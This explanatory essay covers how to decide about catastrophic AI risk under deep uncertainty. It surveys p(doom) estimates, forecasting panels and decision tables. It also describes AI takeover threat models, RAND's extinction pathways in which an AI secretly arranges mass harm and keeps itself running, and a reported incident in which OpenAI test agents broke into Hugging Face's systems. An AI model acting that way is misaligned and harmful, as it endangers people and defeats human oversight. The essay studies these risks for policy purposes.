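# Deciding and preparing when the risk of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain

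## What deep uncertainty is and why catastrophic AI risk is a case of it

Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes or the model that links their actions to those outcomes. Policy analysts developed the idea for problems like climate adaptation, water supply and defence planning. The risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is also deeply uncertain, because nobody has a well-founded probability for one and researchers disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen. Governments, AI companies and many other organisations still have to choose what to do before anyone resolves these questions, since carrying on as before is also a choice.

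### Risk and uncertainty

The term "deep uncertainty" builds on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain where business profits come from. Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. In one of his examples, champagne producers can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion does, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and include it in the price. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling many owners. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

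Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave the best-known examples of uncertainty that cannot be expressed as probabilities. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy is only slightly so. The price of copper twenty years ahead is uncertain, as was the prospect of a European war when he wrote. He said of such things, "We simply do not know." He added that people mostly act as if they had a proper list of probabilities anyway, because they still have to decide, and he thought the economics of his day had turned this pretence into a respectable method.

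Knight thought that when only a single case is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. Whether or not the odds are measurable, people form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. For example, someone who has to bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, must act as though the chances were equal. Knight doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, but he allowed an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. A decision that might bear on human extinction is the largest example of that exception, so on his account the distinction would seem to change nothing there, which is awkward for anyone who wants to rely heavily on it.

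Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, used an urn to show that many thoughtful people do not bet that way. Of the 90 balls in the urn, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player draws one ball and chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
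|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred A to B, and D to C. Red has a chance of exactly one in three, so anyone who prefers A on grounds of probability must think black is less likely than that. D wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, a chance of two in three, while C wins on everything except black. Anyone who prefers D on the same grounds must think C wins less than two times in three, and therefore that black has a chance of more than one in three. No single probability for black fits both choices, but in both, people chose the bet with known odds.

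Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to colleagues, many of them leading economists and statisticians, and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to the orthodox theory. The majority preferred known odds in a pattern that violates Leonard Savage's axioms, and Savage himself was among those who violated them. A minority deliberately preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable. Laboratory studies in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly found the majority pattern, but the size of the effect is debatable. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports a version of the experiment in which the dislike of unknown odds looks like a secondary phenomenon. Knight's claim about conduct is therefore wrong about many people. Experiments with urns cannot settle whether a government *ought* to treat unknown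 odds differently from known ones.

### Deep uncertainty and ignorance

Ellsberg's players knew the colours, the number of balls, the prizes and how a draw leads to a payment. In most questions of long-term policy, that knowledge is missing too. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) therefore gave a wider definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another, the probability distributions for the important variables in those models, and how to value the different outcomes.

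Because the definition includes a lack of agreement, a legislature can be in deep uncertainty even when every expert it hears is confident. If two experts give quite different probabilities with equal confidence, the legislature has no accepted way to tell which of them to believe. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018), written to introduce philosophers to this field, extends the term slightly to cover doubt about which actions are available now and which will be available later. That addition is useful for AI because a government that puts off a halt in development may find in five years that it can no longer impose one.

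Ignorance is a worse condition, in which nobody can even list the possible outcomes. It is as if the player reached into the urn for a ball and pulled out something else. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most capable AI systems, calls this condition "radical uncertainty", a phrase it takes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, and argues that AI presents this problem as well as the trouble with probabilities. The paper contrasts AI with fields such as medicines and workplace safety, where required testing reveals harmful events often enough to count them. A drug trial can uncover an unknown side effect and measure its rate, which in Knight's terms turns uncertainty into risk. The same may happen for some AI harms, such as routine errors, but not for human extinction, which can happen only once and so has no rate to measure.

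When people can name the possible outcomes, they can compare how each action would deal with each one. For outcomes nobody has thought of, they can only keep some general capacity in reserve. AI risk includes both kinds of outcome, so even a long list of named catastrophes covers only the part that people have imagined.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. These outcomes differ a good deal.

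Mass death through misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and an AI system that helps. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for American policymakers, includes large-scale offensive cyber operations and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among these dangers. Loss of control, which requires no malicious person, means that AI systems pursue ends that people did not intend and can no longer correct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates a sudden form from a gradual one. The distinction matters because during a gradual loss there might never be a moment when anyone could raise the alarm. Misuse or loss of control could lead to extinction, but neither has to. An engineered epidemic could kill millions without ending civilisation, and people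 could lose control of their institutions to machines while remaining alive and even comfortable.

Arguments go wrong when people confuse these kinds of catastrophe. Someone shows that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and a listener takes this as evidence for the extinction scenario. Or a sceptic finds a gap in the argument for extinction and concludes that there is nothing to prepare for, though the pathogen is as dangerous as before. The relevant evidence also differs. An AI system that obeyed every instruction would reassure people who fear loss of control, but it would be more useful to a poisoner. The remedies differ too, since controls on laboratory supplies do little about a system that evades its operators. An estimate of "the chance of catastrophe" is therefore of little use unless its author specifies which catastrophe it covers.

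### What nobody knows about AI

No one knows how capable AI systems will become and when, whether people can keep them under control, or how institutions will respond. Each of these unknowns alone would make the problem hard.

People disagree even about how capable AI is today. OpenAI has claimed to have reached artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. But GZERO Media noted that nobody quite agrees on the criteria, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing. If experts cannot agree on whether AI has already passed this threshold, forecasts of when it will pass the next one should be treated with some caution.

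Engineers have experience controlling the systems they have built, but the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet. The two camps disagree partly about how far that experience carries over. This is a disagreement about the model, in Lempert's sense, and more data on today's systems will not necessarily end it.

How institutions will respond is the unknown that technical discussions most easily leave out. Lempert and colleagues observe that the long-term future depends unavoidably on decisions by the people who will live in it. For AI, these include decisions by legislators not yet elected and by rival governments that are watching one another. The three unknowns also interact. If capability rises quickly, institutions have less time to respond, and people might miss a failure of control that they would catch if progress were slower.

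Researchers who try to model the risk run into these gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports that people disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Analysts mostly handle this uncertainty through narrative or by exploring several scenarios, and seldom use explicit probabilities. That is honest, but it gives officials little basis for calculation when they must set a safety threshold or compare policies.

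### The decision table

The standard way to lay out a choice in decision theory, before anyone argues about probabilities, is a table. Each row is an action, each column is a possible state of the world that the decision-maker cannot choose, and each cell is the outcome of taking that action in that state. In Helgeson's example, the rows are roulette bets and the columns are the slots where the ball may land. Ellsberg's four bets form the same kind of table.

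For AI, the rows can be three broad actions. Society can carry on developing AI with no more precaution than it takes now. It can prepare while development continues, by taking measures that make a catastrophe less likely, easier to detect or less harmful. Or it can halt the development of more capable systems. Suppose first that there are only two states: advanced AI is either dangerous by default or controllable with ordinary care. Carrying on in the dangerous state ends in catastrophe. Halting in the controllable state forgoes benefits that people could safely have had. Preparing in the controllable state wastes some money and perhaps some time. People argue most about the cell for preparing in the dangerous state, because the outcome there depends on whether the preparations work.

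Helgeson notes that the standard theory works as designed only if the states, which form the columns, do not depend on the actions. "An AI catastrophe happens" is therefore a bad column, since a halt is supposed to change the chance of a catastrophe. "Advanced AI is dangerous by default" is a better one. Similarly, "other countries stop too" depends on what one's own country does, so a better column is "other countries would follow if we stopped".

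Two columns can be enough to analyse a large problem, crude as they may look. Helgeson describes a study of the Boston water supply that used only two. The planners wanted the existing reservoirs to meet demand in full with 95 per cent reliability. The analysts worked backwards from that target to the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the reservoirs would miss it, rather than forecasting the climate in detail. They could then divide all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". The drawback is that each state lumps together very different conditions. "Too dry" covers everything from slightly too dry to disastrous, and "dangerous by default" covers a range at least as wide.

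*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a draft treaty that would forbid work towards superintelligence, and compares the consequences of error on each side. Humanity may die out if governments wrongly refuse to sign, but if they wrongly halt, they forgo economic, military, scientific and medical gains and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty. The draft's stated reason for the ban is uncertainty about *when* further progress would produce superintelligence, which other people would take as a reason to wait for better evidence. The paper's framing omits the option of preparing while development continues, which makes the choice look starker than it is.

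### Who has to decide

The treaty would need the agreement of the heads of several governments. Most decisions about AI risk belong to people with narrower powers, so their tables list different actions and states of the world. A national legislature can choose among all three actions within its own borders. A frontier firm, meaning a company that develops AI at or near the highest capability reached so far, can halt its own work but has to treat its rivals' conduct as a state of the world. The operator of a power grid or a hospital can halt only its own use of AI, but it can keep the equipment and trained staff to run without AI for a while. That operator has to treat the legislature's choice as a state of the world too.

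Insurers deal with Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty every day. Writers on insurance often argue that private markets can cover risks but not uncertainties. Under the standard economic model, insurers can in theory cover anything because everyone always has a precise personal probability in mind. Defenders of the model cite the highly unusual policies that Lloyd's of London writes. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia reply that Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the approach to probability behind that model, himself made a theoretical case for uncertainty. An insurer that has to price or exclude damage from AI takes a side in this argument, even if unintentionally.

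In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for new safeguards and a slower pace of development. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, quickly backed him. President Trump immediately rejected the idea, saying it might forfeit the American lead over China. A commentator in GZERO Media called the executives' rhetoric exaggerated and pointed to what they stood to gain, including excitement ahead of share offerings and a cover for delays in financing and building data centres. These incentives are a reason to trust the executives less, but they do not show that the executives are wrong. The commentator also recalled earlier panics over printing, radio and television. This comparison provides the group of similar instances that Knight asked for, but it helps only if AI belongs in that group. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned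 from Anthropic over the danger, was vague when people asked how AI would end humanity, and suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. The commentator's stronger objection was that such events could kill people without ending civilisation. But the same commentator expected crises from rogue AI systems and from people misusing AI, and wanted an international body to govern the technology.

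## How to read estimates of the chance of catastrophe

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed it. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)", and in 2026 these numbers began to reach legislators and investors who had never seen them before. They are nearly always one person's judgement, though they look like the output of a calculation. Their meaning depends on the event, the period and what the speaker assumes people will do in the meantime, but people usually leave out these details when they repeat the number.

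### What the speakers meant

Within days, a news summary misstated the period that Hubinger's estimate covered. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in its text, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which had about four years left. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four, so the summary more than doubles the risk he described for those four years. According to MyJoyOnline, he also called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried about AI that may soon be able to improve itself, so a regulator who cited him as grounds for withdrawing today's chatbots would have misread him.

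Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, at first gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. In lectures later in the year, he compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip. His 50% and Hubinger's 10% are for different events under different conditions, so they don't show that Christiano is five times as worried. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run things, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did. His coin flip also assumes that developers build AI as quickly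 and as easily as they can. For a world with realistic policy responses, he gives no figure but calls the risk "exceptionally high".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction over the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that when a BBC interviewer asked him about a chance of more than 10%, potentially within a single decade, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%. His estimates are about the same for ten years as for several decades, so they don't depend much on the length of the period. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton says that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess.

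Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he meant it as a warning that something extremely serious might really happen, not as a prediction. He compared the situation to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Huang is right about where the number comes from, but his objection doesn't answer Hinton's warning. The number is misused when an official multiplies it by eight billion lives and presents the result as an estimate of expected deaths.

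### Surveys and panels

Asking many people makes an estimate depend less on any one person's temperament. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the best-known case against using these numbers in policy, still regard the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts on particular dangers. Participants gave probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with payments for persuading others. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability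 forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in 2023, in which 2,778 AI researchers answered several differently worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact text of one question, which 1,321 of them answered. The most recent panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, and the institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

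| Who answered | Event | Period and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter gave 1% or more |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | No date | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
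| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |

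Much of the apparent disagreement in this table arises because the estimates are for different events. The same LEAP experts give a 62% chance of one kind of harm and a 2% chance of a larger one. The panel's superforecasters put the smaller harm at 70%, higher than the experts did, even though an earlier group of superforecasters, in 2022, was much less worried about extinction than experts were.

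The conditions matter about as much. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Each figure assumes one of these scenarios, so to get an overall chance of catastrophe, a reader has to add a view on how fast AI will progress. Someone who thought rapid progress three times as likely as slow, and ignored everything in between, would get about 8% by 2100. Medians don't combine exactly this way, but the calculation shows that much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about how fast AI will progress.

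The 2023 survey also asked what would follow if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, in that case. These estimates assume that such AI already exists, so they don't measure how likely it is to be built.

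Another panel's estimates look far more alarming than LEAP's, mostly because of the threshold its study set for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rate 24 areas of AI risk, and they judged that 18 of them carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to *New paper*, the study's announcement, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A series of frauds could therefore qualify without causing mass death. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts see a one-in-four chance that the yearly figure reaches $93 billion by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

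Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the 2023 question, which was put to people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard before it began. Estimates vary among professionals too. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. If a survey publishes only an average, readers cannot see that some respondents thought no estimate was possible.

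Even the people who run these panels can misread the results. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP in 2025, it reported the answers to one question as a probability, although the question had asked participants to predict the panel's own later verdict. The institute corrected the report after a reader spotted the mistake (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

### The case against using the numbers in policy

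*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should set all these figures aside. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or their own record, and the essay tries to show that each of these fails for extinction by AI.

Past cases help in estimating a probability only where there is a group of similar cases, as Knight said, which forecasters call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and large accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can also support an estimate, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests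 help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has equations that do this for technology and government. Christiano, whose estimate is among the highest, concedes both points and says that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust their forecasts about elections or geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can earn such a record for very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always states them, while G never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that F is the better forecaster.

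The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they put on what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and all others are negative. For an event with a true chance of one in a thousand, forecaster F says 0.1% and forecaster G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F scores −0.001 and G scores −0.010, so F gains 0.009. If it does happen, G scores better, with −4.6 against F's −6.9. F and G differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, because the other events have true chances above 1%. Over the whole series, F's average advantage is roughly 0.000025 per forecast.

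Luck moves individual scores by a few tenths, over ten thousand times as much. Averaging reduces the effect of luck only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it ten-thousandfold takes ten thousand squared, or a hundred million, forecasts. In general, if G's floor is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴. For the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, so a floor of 1% takes a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could use a track record to detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

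This goes too far, because the hundred million depends on F and G predicting *different* sets of events, so that their luck is independent. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and the same arithmetic gives about a hundred thousand questions. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, which would make for a large but feasible tournament. The objection about reference classes remains. A thousand questions on coups, earthquakes and bank failures would show who is good at judging those events, but it would take a further argument to show that this skill extends to judging the chance of human extinction.

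Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear for humanity's survival are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of their own estimate has reason to raise it slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

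### Replies

Dropping the numbers does not get rid of the guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that numbers fail to communicate, citing Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Her remark seems better evidence that numbers do communicate, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she saw a 15% chance of disaster. Christiano's "meaningful risk" left listeners to guess whether he meant 2% or 50%. Rankings can also leave the probability unclear. A Lancet Commission placed the malicious use of AI in its top category, threats with the potential to cause human extinction by 2100, according to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The category describes what could happen, so a health minister still has to guess how likely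 the commissioners think it is.

A reader who commented on the essay raised a different objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that also help if it is high. The reader seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof may be a good one for a liberal state, but it determines who has to justify a law, not how large the danger is. They also say that such forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, so they aren't telling hospitals or insurers to ignore them.

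Another comment under the essay points out that an estimate of the danger from asteroids can leave out human action, because asteroids arrive regardless, but an estimate for AI can't. AI is dangerous only if people build it, and the people who build it also work to make it controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore hard to say what "the risk if we do nothing" would mean. Some of LEAP's forecasters, for example, wrote that they doubted a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. If a legislature took their low estimates as a reason not to pass such rules, it would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low.

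Forecasters can also reply that people can check their accuracy on nearer-term questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 and to which superforecasters had given 2.3%. Clean technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals they failed to beat a simple rule that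 extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

These results don't show who is right about extinction, since the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about the long-run risks. Still, the superforecasters' errors on AI weaken the case for relying on their 0.38% estimate. They expected slower progress than actually occurred, and LEAP's forecasters, including the optimists, agree that faster progress raises the danger. It seems likely that the superforecasters were less worried in 2022 partly because they underestimated AI's speed, though the tournament would have to be rerun to find out how much this mattered.

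People who worry about an AI catastrophe can also be good at forecasting near-term AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts were close to the actual results on most tests related to AI research. That makes their views on how capable AI will become somewhat more credible. Whether capable AI would go on to kill people is a separate question, and nobody has scored forecasts about it.

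### A case that theory did settle

Physicists once answered a question about the end of the world without any past cases to go on. In 1942, during the early planning of the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion gave off enough heat to cause more, the burning would spread through the whole atmosphere. Whether this would happen depended on how fast fusion would add energy to a region of hot air and how fast that region would lose energy as radiation, and the physicists could estimate both. Hans Bethe's early calculations made ignition look practically impossible. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, written after the first bombs had gone off, found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature, even on generous assumptions about the rate of fusion.

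This episode shows how much theory it takes to dismiss such a fear, though people sometimes cite it as an example of groundless fear among experts. The physicists relied on well-tested laws and a calculation that anyone with the training could repeat, rather than on the median of their opinions. Even excellent theory can leave something out. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. For AI, neither the worried nor the sceptics know of two quantities they could compare to settle the matter.

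### Taking the pathways one at a time

When no theory covers the whole question, an analyst can break it into pathways and ask what each one would require. Researchers at RAND did this for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate in their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave no overall probability, and instead tried to show that extinction could not happen in each scenario. They ruled out extinction from nuclear war but could not rule it out from pathogens. They thought the climate scenario was plausible, because an AI might arrange the manufacture of huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. In any scenario, an AI would also need, among other things, the aim of killing everybody, access to physical systems, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

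The Breakthrough Journal, whose writers come from debates about climate and nuclear power and describe themselves as sceptics of p(doom), found RAND's result odd. RAND set nuclear war aside because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. The critics asked why an AI could secretly take over factories to make greenhouse gases but not to make more warheads. This is a good question, because the analysis seems to let one industry grow while holding the other fixed. But the inconsistency is no reason to worry less, since one way to fix it is to assume that the AI could build warheads too, which would make nuclear war a possible route to extinction again. The Lancet Commission already lists nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, among the threats that could end humanity.

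The critics' more useful complaint is that extinction is the wrong standard. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would be a catastrophe even if some people survived, but a government that prepares only for extinction might leave it out of its plans.

Describing pathways to catastrophe also lets people argue about the parts. Suppose a scenario needs four conditions, each with a one-in-two chance. If they are independent, the scenario has a chance of about 6%. If a single advance in AI would bring about all four together, the chance is close to 50%, about eight times higher. Engineers can investigate whether one advance would do that. But a list of pathways leaves out any that nobody has imagined, so closing the listed ones one by one can give a false sense that the total risk is small.

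*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to keep adding to the list and to put figures on it, modelled on an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. In the 2024 version, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The exercise specifies the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever occurred, but an insurer that knows which buildings it covers downwind can estimate its loss. For AI, one team would regularly write similarly detailed scenarios, while a separate team of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Officials would then combine the results. The paper stresses that the teams should stay independent, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story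 are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

The simplest version of the mathematics comes from ordinary insurance. Harmful events occur at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum. For example, using invented figures, an event that happens once in fifty years on average and costs $200 billion each time has an expected cost of $4 billion a year and about an 18% chance of happening at least once in any ten years. A method that used only recorded history would put both figures at zero until the first disaster. The paper divides possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and each round of the exercise moves some of them from the third group into the second. It also argues that the method would restrain pessimism, because implausible scenarios would also need the underwriters'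 approval.

The method seems better at estimating how large losses would be than how often they would occur. An underwriter estimating how often an AI will help someone release a pathogen has no more past cases to draw on than Hinton does, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the estimate another guess. But it would be a guess about something specific, so other people could dispute it line by line. The method is best used for the wide range of disasters short of extinction. It is of little use for extinction itself, because the loss has no price and the event cannot recur.

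### From the estimate to the decision

If a witness tells a parliamentary committee that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the clerk should record the number along with the event, the period, the expected cause and whose judgement it is. Hubinger's estimate, for example, would be recorded as one researcher's judgement of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036, mainly through future systems that improve themselves. If the witness cannot specify the event and the period, the committee has learned that the witness is worried, which may be worth knowing, but it does not have an estimate.

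The committee can then look for other estimates of the same event and keep them separate from estimates of other events. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median in the tournament was 0.38%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The committee should not reduce these to a single figure, because the result would depend too much on which average it chose. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median. A quarter of the experts in the tournament gave answers above 12% and a quarter gave answers below 0.25%, so the committee should not treat the ends of that range as hard limits.

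A committee can learn most from a witness by asking what would change their mind, and by how much. For example, people disagree about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked the company's systems. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over and did not treat people as obstacles. The Breakthrough Journal says the agents used tactics they had learned in training, in a badly secured test with the usual safeguards switched off, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in released products under reasonable safeguards. A committee can't settle that dispute, but it can ask both sides what they would conclude if a released model did the same thing with its safeguards on, or if several more years passed without such an incident. It should record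 their answers with a date. If either side says nothing would change its estimate, more evidence on that point will not bring the two sides closer, and the committee should not wait for it.

The committee then uses the whole range when it chooses between carrying on, preparing and halting. It can compare its options once with the chance of extinction at 0.4% and again at 12%. If the same option looks best both times, the committee can stop arguing about the number. If the option that looks best changes somewhere in between, say at 2%, the disagreement that matters is whether the chance is above or below that point, and members can ask their witnesses why their estimates fall on one side or the other.

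## Whether the outcome is inevitable

A decision table is useful only if its rows are real options, and people who argue about AI often say that some of them are not. One common claim is that somebody will build superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) whatever anyone else does, which would make halting impossible. Another is that building it means certain doom, so preparing would end the same way as carrying on, and only halting would help. Optimists say that society will adapt to AI as it adapted to cars and television, so preparing is mostly a waste. Anyone who holds the first two views has nothing left to decide, because no available option would change the outcome.

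### Why people think someone will build it

The financial rewards for developing AI are enormous. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest such offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Competition is also close. In an essay covered by WPXI, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models are seldom more than a year behind them. If one firm quit, the others would soon catch up to where it had stopped.

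The US and Chinese governments, which are best placed to slow the AI race, talk as if they intend to win it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to GZERO Media. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

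OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes a version of the claim in which nobody has to want the result. If a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can, even people who use AI, then human managers only slow the company down. Its owners therefore have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens across the world economy, competition ends human control of commerce. The author thinks many people in the industry expect something like this and rarely say so.

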